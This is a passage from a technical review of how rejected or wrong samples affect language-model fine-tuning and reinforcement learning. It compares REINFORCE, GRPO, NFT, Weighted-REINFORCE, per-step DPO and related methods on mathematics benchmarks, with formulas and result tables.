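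$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;+\; \delta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second part imitates all the old samples, right and wrong. It averages to zero for fresh samples, but for stale ones it pulls the policy back towards the model that generated them. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) likewise describes the method as supervised fine-tuning towards the old policy, which keeps the new one close to responses that the data cover. The shift also makes the total weight $S$ equal to $\delta$, so it counteracts squeezing. On hard prompts, however, it can make the model imitate its own wrong answers. At a pass rate of 0.05 and $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the weight on a wrong answer is $-0.05 + 0.1 = 0.05$, which is positive.

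*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared asymmetric REINFORCE with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning method that compares each reward with its group's average. In off-policy training, asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 46.4%. Asymmetric REINFORCE was more accurate than GRPO on MATH-500 (79.2% versus 70.2%), but less accurate on one set of problems from the AMC competition and two from the AIME, including the 2025 AIME (14.2% versus 18.5%).

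Le Roux and colleagues object that a lower baseline gains stability by giving up information. To guarantee stability it generally has to equal the lowest reward, and rejected samples then have no weight at all. Their experiments even favour a change in the opposite direction. With rewards of 1 and −1, a share $p$ of right answers and a baseline $c$, the share of the total weight on right answers is

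$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{1+(1-2p)\,c}$$

TOPR was most accurate on both GSM8K and MATH when this share was 10% to 20%, and it did much worse above 50%. In a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a share of 10% to 20% requires raising the baseline from 0 to between 0.6 and 0.8. The two recommendations are compatible because TOPR gradually reduces the influence of old failures and asymmetric REINFORCE doesn't. The formula ignores this reduction, so the rejected samples' actual influence was smaller than 80% to 90%.

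Le Roux and colleagues got slightly better results by changing the mix of samples than by changing the baseline. In one version, they drew 64 solutions per problem, kept only the first correct one and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. After several rounds on GSM8K, this version reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for sampling uniformly from all the solutions. It helped less in early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

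### The same fault in group-based reinforcement learning

In GRPO, the weights of a group of samples sum to zero, but *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's thesis, still includes GRPO among the methods that use negative gradients and extends the squeezing analysis to them. The weights balance across whole responses. As with a DPO pair, this doesn't protect the later tokens of a wrong solution, because those tokens follow text that no accepted solution contains.

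The balance can also fail when one program generates samples while another updates the model. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that each weight multiplies a log-probability under the current policy. If the log-probabilities of right and wrong responses have changed by different amounts since sampling, their contributions to the loss no longer cancel, and training becomes unstable. Dividing each response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated it, and clipping that ratio, normally keeps the two contributions close in size.

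Squeezing describes a single update, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* tests whether it predicts the course of a whole training run. The paper takes responses from the finished model and measures, at earlier checkpoints, whether the positive and negative parts of the gradient each made those responses more likely. With DPO on UltraFeedback, the positive part accounted for most of the increase in likelihood on prompts like those in training. On prompts from another dataset, the negative part made the final responses less likely early in training and more likely later. With PPO and GRPO on fresh samples, the negative part mainly offset the positive part, which may help keep the model exploring.

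Negative gradients therefore do not steadily push every run towards the outputs that were already most likely before training. But the method measures movement towards the model's final state, whether good or bad, so it cannot show that the negative gradients were harmless.

### How hard to push: evidence from image generation

*FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how damage depends on the strength of the push in an image generator. The study fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which turns noise into a picture by predicting a velocity at each step. Imitation reduces the squared error of that prediction on accepted images. Repulsion subtracts the squared error on rejected images, multiplied by a weight, from the loss. Like a signed reward, this subtracted term has no lower limit.

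GenEval tests whether a picture shows the combination of objects in the prompt. ImageReward is a learned estimate of human preference. Guidance is a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence during generation.

| Treatment of rejected images | GenEval, no guidance | GenEval, guidance 3 | ImageReward, guidance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Ignored | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.03 |
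| Repulsion, weight 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.07 |
| Repulsion, weight 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | −0.28 |
| Repulsion, weight 10 | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| FlowCPO, weight 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Mild repulsion performed about as well as training on accepted images alone, and slightly better on GenEval. Repulsion ten times as strong wiped out nearly all the gain without guidance and greatly lowered the images' reward scores, and repulsion a hundred times as strong destroyed the image model.

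FlowCPO gives the model a target instead of repelling it from rejected images. It reflects the model's prediction around that of a running average of its recent versions, and trains the reflection to fit the rejected images. Suppose the average predicts a velocity of 3 and the rejected image's velocity is 5. In the simplest version, the reflection fits best when the model predicts 1, whereas repulsion would keep rewarding predictions further from 5. FlowCPO's loss can't fall below zero, but training also diverged at a weight of 10, so a bounded loss doesn't by itself make training stable.

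The source of the rejected images also mattered. When the starting model had generated the pairs, FlowDPO, an adaptation of DPO to these models, scored 0.81 on GenEval, compared with 0.74 for imitation. When other models had generated them, FlowDPO scored 0.61 and imitation 0.67. This fits the concern about pushing down responses that the policy would rarely produce, although the two datasets also had different prompts.

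### Which remedy addresses which fault

| Fault | Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses become less likely as the margin grows | Add a likelihood term for the accepted response | The rejected response's probability can still go to other bad responses |
| The two responses have similar hidden vectors | Drop pairs with high CHES scores | May discard most of the data |
| The rejected response is already unlikely | Imitate both responses before DPO, or draw fresh samples | Imitating both makes the model worse until DPO corrects it |
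| Old rejected samples keep their full weight | TOPR's importance weights | Requires each response's probability under the policy that wrote it |
| Rejected samples outweigh accepted ones | Lower the baseline | Less learning from failures, and imitation of them on hard prompts |

The models had written both responses in every pair themselves, so fresh samples would not have prevented the fall in refusals. The harm came from treating an acceptable response as a failure because another scored higher. A developer who uses a checker can avoid this by never pairing two right answers. But a reward model almost always gives two good responses different scores, so pairing responses by rank alone will pair good responses with each other whenever the model already does well on a prompt.

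## What do rejected samples add when the model keeps sampling during training?

If a model writes fresh answers throughout training and a checker marks them right or wrong, imitating the right answers produces most of the gain in average accuracy. In the comparisons below, also training on the wrong ones raised the average by zero to about six points. It also kept the model's answers more varied, which matters when someone can sample many attempts at a problem. Training on wrong answers alone worked for two models and failed for two others.

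### How REINFORCE and GRPO weight each sample

REINFORCE is the simplest reinforcement-learning method for a language model. It samples $n$ responses to a prompt and multiplies the score of each one, the gradient of its log-probability, by its reward:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x), \qquad r_i\in\{+1,-1\}$$

A right answer has the same weight on an easy prompt as on a hard one, and so does a wrong answer. GRPO, which became the usual choice for reasoning models after DeepSeek-R1, replaces the reward with an advantage that depends on the rest of the group:

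$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. If a fraction $p$ of the group's answers are right, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a right answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. The table gives the weights for groups of eight.

| Right answers out of 8 | REINFORCE: right | REINFORCE: wrong | GRPO: right | GRPO: wrong |
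|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | – | 0 | – |

GRPO gives the most weight to answers with the rarer outcome in their group. The weights in a group always sum to zero, so a group whose answers are all right or all wrong has no effect. But REINFORCE still lowers the probability of all eight answers when every one is wrong.

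Both methods usually make several updates from one batch, so they multiply each token's weight by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time. They also clip this ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2. With these limits, a token in a right answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a wrong answer stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

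On fresh samples, the score identity makes REINFORCE's average update $2\nabla_\theta p$, twice that of filtering. GRPO's average update for large groups is $\nabla_\theta p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. All three average updates therefore point in the same direction for any one prompt. The methods differ in how much weight they give each prompt, how noisy their estimates are, and how they behave when the samples are slightly out of date.

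### Accepted samples alone come close to GRPO

Xiong and colleagues compared these methods on problems from NuminaMath, with four samples per prompt. Their RAFT++ adds the probability ratio and clipping to RAFT and trains only on correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem at temperature 1.0.

| Method | Uses wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
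|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

On the Qwen model, adding the ratio and clipping to RAFT raised its score by 3.8 points, and GRPO, which also uses wrong answers, scored a further 0.2 points higher. The gain over RAFT depended on clipping, since adding the ratio alone lowered the score. DPO in rounds, which also uses wrong answers, reached only 48.8 on the same model.

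RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations, when its entropy had fallen low, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues concluded that wrong answers help by keeping the model exploring, since a low-entropy policy rarely produces a new kind of solution.

Their own experiments suggest that clipping is part of the cause. On the Llama model, raising the upper limit on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one from 1.2 to 1.28 kept RAFT++'s entropy steadier and improved its later training, even though it still trained on no wrong answers. The upper limit mainly restricts rare tokens. At a limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before clipping stops it, while a token with probability 0.9 would have to pass 1.08, which is impossible.

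### Prompts with only wrong answers

Plain REINFORCE did worse than RAFT++ on both models, and on Llama it also did worse than RAFT. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues removed different groups of prompts from the Llama run. Dropping prompts whose four answers were all wrong gave by far the largest gain in training reward, while dropping those with four right answers had little effect. Dropping both kinds, a version they called Reinforce-Rej, gave slightly better reward and steadier entropy. Reinforce-Rej keeps the weights of 1 and −1 on the remaining prompts, so it still learns from wrong answers, but only on prompts that the model also answered correctly at least once.

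A weak model often gets every sample in a group wrong. At a pass rate of 0.13, roughly the Llama model's starting average on the benchmarks, all four samples in a group are wrong 57% of the time. REINFORCE then lowers the probability of all four answers, with no correct sample to shift that probability toward.

Xiong and colleagues concluded that GRPO beats REINFORCE mainly because it gives no weight to prompts whose samples are all wrong, and that dividing by the standard deviation matters little. But in one of their runs, subtracting the group's mean reward, which also gives all-wrong groups zero weight, moved the model further from its starting point without improving the reward. So either the weights on mixed groups must also matter, or something else in the implementation does.

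RAFT++ trails Reinforce-Rej by 0.3 points on Qwen and 0.9 on Llama. These are small differences between single scores, so the experiment gives little reason to think that wrong answers improved average accuracy.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split REINFORCE in two. One run trained only on right answers, with weight 1, and the other only on wrong answers, with weight −1. They used the 7,500 training problems from MATH and drew eight samples per prompt. To measure variety as well as accuracy, they generated 256 answers to each test problem and computed pass@$k$ for $k$ from 1 to 256. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, were:

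| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC 2023 pass@1 | AMC 2023 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
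| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

A model trained only on wrong answers gained 12.5 points of pass@1 on MATH and lost nothing at pass@256. A model trained only on right answers lost 5.7 points at pass@256, or about 285 of the 5,000 test problems. That model was ahead of the starting model at $k = 2$ but behind it at $k = 4$. The pattern on AIME 2025 is much less certain because the test has only 30 problems, so a 3.3-point gap at pass@256 is one problem. Weighted-REINFORCE led wrong-only training by one problem there, and wrong-only training led GRPO by one.

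The paper's pass@1 results agree with those of Xiong and colleagues more closely than its title suggests. Training only on right answers scored an average of 49.4 across the three tests, the same as GRPO, while training only on wrong answers scored 48.9. The paper's evidence for training on wrong answers comes from its results with many attempts per problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) had reported that reinforcement learning with a checker makes right answers more likely at low $k$ but narrows the range of problems a model can solve at all. The entropy curves of Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on right answers causes most of this narrowing. Entropy dropped quickly in the right-only run, stayed near the starting level in the wrong-only run, and fell by an intermediate amount with PPO and GRPO.

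Zhu and colleagues trained a second model, Qwen3-4B, in its "non-thinking" mode, which omits the long reasoning that its "thinking" mode writes. Wrong-only training reached 94.0% pass@1 on MATH and GRPO reached 93.9%, close to the 94.5% that the model already achieved in thinking mode. Right-only training didn't improve the model and made it clearly worse on MATH and AMC 2023. This is good evidence that penalizing wrong answers can bring out an ability a model already has.

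### Where the probability goes

Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the token-level rule behind the squeezing effect. When training lowers one token's probability, most of what it loses goes to the alternatives the model already prefers. If the model is nearly sure of a token, such as one that grammar requires, that token's probability hardly changes even when the answer as a whole is wrong. Once the model stops making a mistake, no wrong samples remain, so the updates stop. By contrast, an entropy bonus, another common way to preserve variety, lowers likely tokens and raises implausible ones whether or not the answer is right.

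Ren and Sutherland attribute damage to the same rule. Whether the rule helps depends on how good the model's preferred alternatives are, so training only on wrong samples should work best on models that already know the subject well.

The formulas that Zhu and colleagues give for the logits include an extra factor, the wrong token's own probability, which would make updates against rare wrong tokens very small. This factor comes from differentiating the token's probability, but the training loss divides by the probability at sampling time, so the factor cancels on fresh samples. For a wrong token with probability 0.01, the paper's formula gives a push of 0.0099 on its logit, while the actual loss gives 0.99. Training penalizes rare wrong tokens infrequently only because the model rarely samples them.

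### Two objectives that differ by a constant

As the score identity implies, the right-only and wrong-only runs have the same objective. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, their losses are $-p$ and $1-p$, which differ only by a constant. With unlimited fresh samples and no clipping, these two runs and the combined run would follow the same path.

The large differences in pass@256 must come from real training's departures from this ideal: small groups, several updates per batch, clipping, and averaging over responses of different lengths. Sampling noise is a likely cause. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely right solutions. Right-only training reinforces whichever one the model happens to sample, making that solution more likely than the other and so more likely to be sampled again. In wrong-only training, chance determines which wrong answers become less likely, but both right solutions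 tend to become more likely together.

Prompts that the model has already mastered add to the difference. When all eight answers are right, right-only training still favours the particular solutions in the batch, although the updates average to zero. Wrong-only training has no samples from such a prompt, and GRPO gives all eight answers zero weight. Zhu and colleagues found that the right-only run had the largest share of fully solved training prompts, but they did not test the noise from these updates as a separate cause.

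### Weighted-REINFORCE

Wrong-only training got noticeably worse after hundreds of updates. Weighted-REINFORCE avoids this by keeping a small weight on right answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

A right answer then has weight 0.1 and a wrong one −1. In a group with four of each, the wrong answers have ten times as much total weight, whereas GRPO would weight the two sides equally. The method matched or beat PPO and GRPO on most values of $k$. But the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of weights, because PPO and GRPO had a small KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues left it out of the one-sided runs because those did better without it.

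### One-sided training on other models

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the one-sided runs on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. To train on both kinds of answer, they used DAPO, a version of GRPO that raises the upper clipping limit, drops the KL penalty, and skips prompts whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. They trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per prompt.

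| Model | Right answers only | Wrong answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | improved | improved | improved most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | fell sharply, then recovered by guessing answers without reasoning | fluctuated and produced garbled text | improved |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | got worse | got worse | improved |

Wrong-only training only equalled DAPO at pass@32 even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model on which it had looked best. Qwen3-8B-Base produced garbled text, as the token-level rule predicts for a run that goes on too long. Each update takes probability from the tokens the model was using and spreads it over the rest of the vocabulary, and the loss includes no right answers to move it back.

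Tang and colleagues say that training on right answers sharpens what a model already does, while training on wrong answers helps it discover new reasoning. They measured discovery by the share of short word sequences in a response that had never appeared earlier in training. Wrong-only training scored highest, followed by DAPO and then right-only training. But garbled text also contains many new sequences, so this measure doesn't show whether the new reasoning was good. The results for the distilled model are better evidence. Wrong-only training gave it a lower reward on the training problems than right-only training did, but higher accuracy on held-out validation problems.

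They also multiplied the weight of either right or wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Doubling the weight on right answers had much the same effect as halving the weight on wrong ones, as expected, because their optimizer, AdamW, largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient. Validation accuracy was highest when right answers had half their usual weight relative to wrong ones. This ratio multiplies DAPO's advantages, which already depend on the pass rate, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.1 in Weighted-REINFORCE.

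Weighted-REINFORCE scored higher than DAPO on all three models, averaging 37.4, 45.3 and 60.9 over five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 36.3, 44.1 and 60.1 for DAPO. The gains of about one point are not much larger than the reported spread of 0.5 to 0.8. Tang and colleagues also tested each model every five steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks. This inflates every method's score and favours methods whose scores fluctuate most.

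Extra weight on wrong answers also widened the mismatch in token probabilities between the programs used for generation and training, which can make training collapse. Tang and colleagues therefore proposed A3PO, which favours exploration only early in training. It doubles the weight of the most likely fifth of tokens in wrong answers and the least likely fifth in right ones, then gradually returns both weights to normal over 200 steps. On Qwen3-8B-Base, A3PO averaged 53.2 on three mathematics tests, against 51.8 without the gradual reduction and 48.3 without any extra weight.

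A single run can also make an unstable method look safe. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) repeated training with identical settings and extra weight on wrong answers. One run stayed fairly stable, but another collapsed after about step 78, and the number of problems it could not solve at all rose above 110.

Training only on samples judged right can fail outside mathematics too. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) adapts models that find the place on a screen an instruction refers to, without using labels for the correct location. When the model learned only from locations it had guessed to be right, the training reward rose faster, but accuracy barely improved and later fell because the model was settling on its own wrong guesses. On an easier benchmark, where those guesses were more reliable, combining accepted and rejected samples worked better. Because the labels were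 uncertain, this result is weak evidence about training with an accurate checker.

### Learning the accepted distribution from rejected samples

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found a way to train on wrong answers by maximum likelihood, without treating them as something to push away. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning, starts from the observation that a model's output is a mixture. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that generates the samples, $\pi^+$ its distribution over right answers and $\pi^-$ its distribution over wrong ones. Then

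$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x) = p\,\pi^+(y\mid x) + (1-p)\,\pi^-(y\mid x)$$

The sampling policy is known and the group of samples gives an estimate of $p$, so either of the other two distributions determines the remaining one. NFT trains a policy $\pi_\theta$ to match $\pi^+$ and defines an implicit policy for wrong answers from it:

$$\pi_\theta^-(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)-p\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-p}$$

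Fitting this implicit policy to the wrong answers changes $\pi_\theta$, the only network involved. In the four-answer example, where 80% of answers are right, the wrong answer C has probability 0.15, so it makes up 75% of the wrong answers. The implicit policy gives C the required 75% exactly when $\pi_\theta(C) = 0$.

With $R = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{NFT}} = \begin{cases}-\log R & \text{if } y \text{ is right}\\[2pt] -\log\dfrac{1-pR}{1-p} & \text{if } y \text{ is wrong}\end{cases}$$

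Chen and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, fitting the wrong answers alone leads to $\pi_\theta = \pi^+$, the same distribution that imitating the right answers leads to. In this theory, rejected samples give a better estimate of the distribution that filtering already targets.

In the gradient of the loss, the log-probability of a right answer always has weight 1, and that of a wrong answer has weight $-pR/(1-pR)$. At $p = 0.5$, the weight on a wrong answer starts at −1 and shrinks to −0.05 once the answer has become ten times less likely. The penalty therefore shrinks as the wrong answer becomes less likely, which protects against the damage that stale negatives can do.

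If a wrong answer becomes more likely, the weight grows, and at $R = 1/p$ the logarithm is undefined. NFT prevents this by setting a minimum value for the fraction inside the logarithm. A minimum near zero penalized wrong answers very heavily when they became more likely, and it reduced accuracy, so Chen and colleagues set the minimum to 1.

At $R = 1$, NFT's weights are 1 for accepted samples and $-p/(1-p)$ for rejected ones. Multiplying both by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which emphasizes hard prompts, gives GRPO's advantages, $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. NFT and GRPO therefore have identical gradients as long as the samples come from the current policy. Once the policy has moved, GRPO drops a token from the update when its ratio passes the clipping limit, while NFT reduces the token's weight gradually.

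In practice, NFT applies the loss to each token, because the probabilities of whole responses vary too widely. The proof doesn't cover this version, because NFT uses the pass rate for the whole problem at every position, while the mixture formula for a single token requires the chance of success given the text so far. That chance may be near zero late in a wrong solution.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods with the same data, software and general settings. The averages cover six mathematics benchmarks.

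| Method | 7B average | 7B on AIME 2025 | 32B average | 32B on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.6 | 5.5 | 29.6 | 1.0 |
| RFT (right answers only) | 48.3 | 13.4 | 52.8 | 19.1 |
| GRPO | 49.5 | 17.1 | – | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 18.7 | 59.9 | 33.4 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 18.3 | 59.2 | 31.5 |

NFT, which also trains on wrong answers, scored 3.4 points higher than RFT with the 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points higher with the 32-billion-parameter one. Since NFT's loss on right answers is ordinary imitation, this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the negative term. RFT still accounted for about 80% of the total improvement at 32 billion parameters. RFT's entropy fell during training, while that of NFT and DAPO rose.

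Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong answers matter more in larger models because larger models memorize right answers more easily. But their models differed in more than size. The smaller was Qwen2.5-Math, which had extensive mathematical training, and the larger was the general-purpose Qwen2.5.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies used the same 7-billion-parameter model but trained and tested it in different ways.

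| | Xiong and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | about 860,000, from NuminaMath | 7,500, from MATH | the DAPO mathematics set |
| Samples per prompt | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Updates per batch | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Comparison method | GRPO and others, each tuned | GRPO and PPO with a KL penalty | DAPO |
| Main measure | average accuracy | pass@1 to pass@256 | average accuracy and pass@32 |

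Much of the conflict over training only on correct answers comes from the choice of measure. Solving a problem once in 256 attempts adds almost nothing to an average over 16 answers, so the loss of variety that Xiong and colleagues saw in the entropy curve hardly showed in the scores. Whether the loss matters depends on how people will use the model. A high pass@256 is useful only if something can pick out the right answer from 256, and the measure also counts answers that are right by luck.

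The amount of repetition probably also matters. At 1,024 prompts per batch, a hundred batches go through MATH almost 14 times but cover only 12% of NuminaMath. Right-only training on MATH therefore repeatedly reinforced the same problems, including many the model had already solved, so one would expect the model to lose the most variety there.

The number of updates per batch may explain part of the difference in wrong-only training. By the sixteenth update, the wrong answers come from a noticeably older policy than the one being trained, so Tang and colleagues' runs were more exposed to stale wrong answers than Zhu and colleagues' runs. Nobody has varied only this setting in a wrong-only run, and the two groups also started from different models.

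Gains over the starting model are not comparable between the papers either. On MATH or its 500-problem subset, Xiong and colleagues reported that GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 41.3% to 81.3%, while Zhu and colleagues reported a rise from 63.2% to 76.3%, and Chen and colleagues one from 69.0% to 80.4%. The apparent gain from the same method thus ranges from 11 to 40 points, mostly because the starting scores differ.

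One reason is prompt format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that putting questions into the official chat format sharply lowers this model's accuracy before training, so part of the later gain comes from adjusting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers against official releases and standardized tests, and found discrepancies. Comparing two trained models from the same paper avoids most of this problem.

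### Qwen2.5-Math also improves with random rewards

Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve even when the rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained it with GRPO, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Under random rewards, the "accepted" and "rejected" samples differ only by chance, so contrast between right and wrong answers can't have produced the gain. A large improvement on this model and benchmark therefore doesn't show that the model learned from its mistakes.

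There are three competing explanations for the gain. *Spurious Rewards* attributes it to clipping. Without clipping, updates from random rewards would average to zero. Clipping restricts rare tokens more than common ones, so it can strengthen behaviors learned in earlier training, such as this model's tendency to reason in code.

Another explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports in a review of the debate that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

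The third explanation is that strong models suffer less from random rewards. Its supporters argue that the clipping effect is too small to provide a training signal, and they point to gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes entropy. Training on right answers and training on wrong answers also have opposite effects on entropy, so some of the benefit credited to wrong answers could come from holding entropy at a useful level, which other methods might also do.

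The starting model affects the outcome. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, and the results differed. The first checkpoint had seen 3,896 billion tokens, and the second had seen only 5 billion more.

*Checking the Checkers* reports that the random-reward gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, so that test is a better place to look for the effect of rejected samples. NFT beat RFT there by 4.9 points with the 7-billion-parameter model and by 12.4 with the 32-billion-parameter one, both larger than its average lead. The test has only 30 problems, but each figure averages 32 attempts at every problem. These are the strongest results in favour of using wrong answers.

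There is little evidence from outside the Qwen family. The three models that Tang and colleagues trained, and every model in the studies by Zhu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, are Qwen models or derived from one. The exception is the Llama model trained by Xiong and colleagues, on which the best method that used wrong answers scored 0.9 points higher than the best method that didn't.

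## What if a rejected sample is partly or wholly right?

A checker that compares final answers gives one label to a whole solution. A rejected solution may still consist mostly of sound steps, and an accepted one may include a false step that did not affect the final answer. The checker can also mislabel the answer itself, by rejecting a right one or accepting a wrong one.

### False steps inside accepted solutions

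*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an accepted solution that contains a false step. Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much. The model doubles 100 and writes that Betty needs $200, then, without using that figure, halves 100 and reaches the right answer, $5. The checker accepts the solution, so imitation training teaches the model the false step too.

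Filtering makes false steps rarer but does not remove them. Suppose 10% of a model's solutions contain a certain false step, and 40% of those succeed, compared with 80% of all solutions. The step then appears in 5% of the accepted solutions.

Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on these, then sampled correct solutions from those models for RFT. RFT on a given set of problems did as well as supervised fine-tuning on twice as many. But when they kept adding correct solutions to the same problems, accuracy stopped improving, and on GSM8K it fell.

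To test whether false steps were responsible, they inserted extra ones into the accepted solutions, choosing steps after which the model usually failed. Every solution still ended in the right answer. The model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had generated them, and it often wrote more such steps itself.

### Scoring a step by sampling continuations

Setlur and colleagues measure the worth of a step by how much it changes the chance of success. Let $Q_i$ be the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from the end of step $i$. The advantage of the step is

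$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

To estimate $Q_i$, a program cuts the solution off after step $i$, has the model finish it several times and counts the right answers. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time from the start, 70% after step 1, 5% after step 2 and 5% after step 3. The advantages of the three steps are then +0.10, −0.65 and 0. Only step 2 has a negative advantage, because step 3 continues from the mistake without lowering the success rate further.

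If the model generates new solutions throughout training, labels on whole solutions contain the same information as labels on individual steps, because a step's average reward over many solutions equals its chance of success. A fixed dataset rarely has enough solutions that share a step to calculate that average.

Their method, per-step DPO, builds its preference pairs as follows:

1. Sample eight wrong solutions to each problem.
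2. Estimate the chance of success after every step.
3. Cut each solution off after the first step with the lowest estimate.
4. Pair the shortened solution, as the rejected response, with a complete right one.

The estimate in step 2 is the chance that at least one of five continuations is right, which makes it less noisy when most continuations succeed. Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on a certain distribution of pairs has the same optimum as imitating every step with a weight of $e^{A_i/\beta}$. In the theorem, the two responses in a pair are identical until the step that differs. The practical method does not guarantee this, so it still lowers the probability of the sound steps before the mistake.

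### What the eightfold claim measured

The "eight-fold" in the paper's title refers to the number of synthetic problems. Supervised fine-tuning would need about eight times as many as per-step DPO to reach the same test error. This figure doesn't include the compute used to sample continuations after every step.

The gain from eight times as much data is also smaller than it may sound. In the fitted curves for supervised fine-tuning, the error rate is proportional to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of synthetic examples. An eightfold increase therefore cuts errors by 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The gain from RFT is equivalent to doubling the data, which cuts errors by 10% and 3%.

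Setlur and colleagues found that ordinary DPO, which paired whole right solutions with whole wrong ones, did not improve on the fine-tuned model even after they tuned $\beta$. In their experiments, rejected samples were therefore useful only when cut at the bad step. They lowered the error on MATH further by applying the same procedure to accepted solutions, so that a solution with a right answer but a weak step also supplied a rejected response.

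The method fails when the estimates are misleading. Setlur and colleagues showed this with a small planning task in which a model must give the path from the center of a star-shaped graph to one of its ends. Only the first node after the center is hard to predict. Per-step DPO sharply reduced test error when applied to a briefly trained model. It did not help a model that had already memorized the training graphs, because the memorized first node led to success on those graphs and so received a high value.

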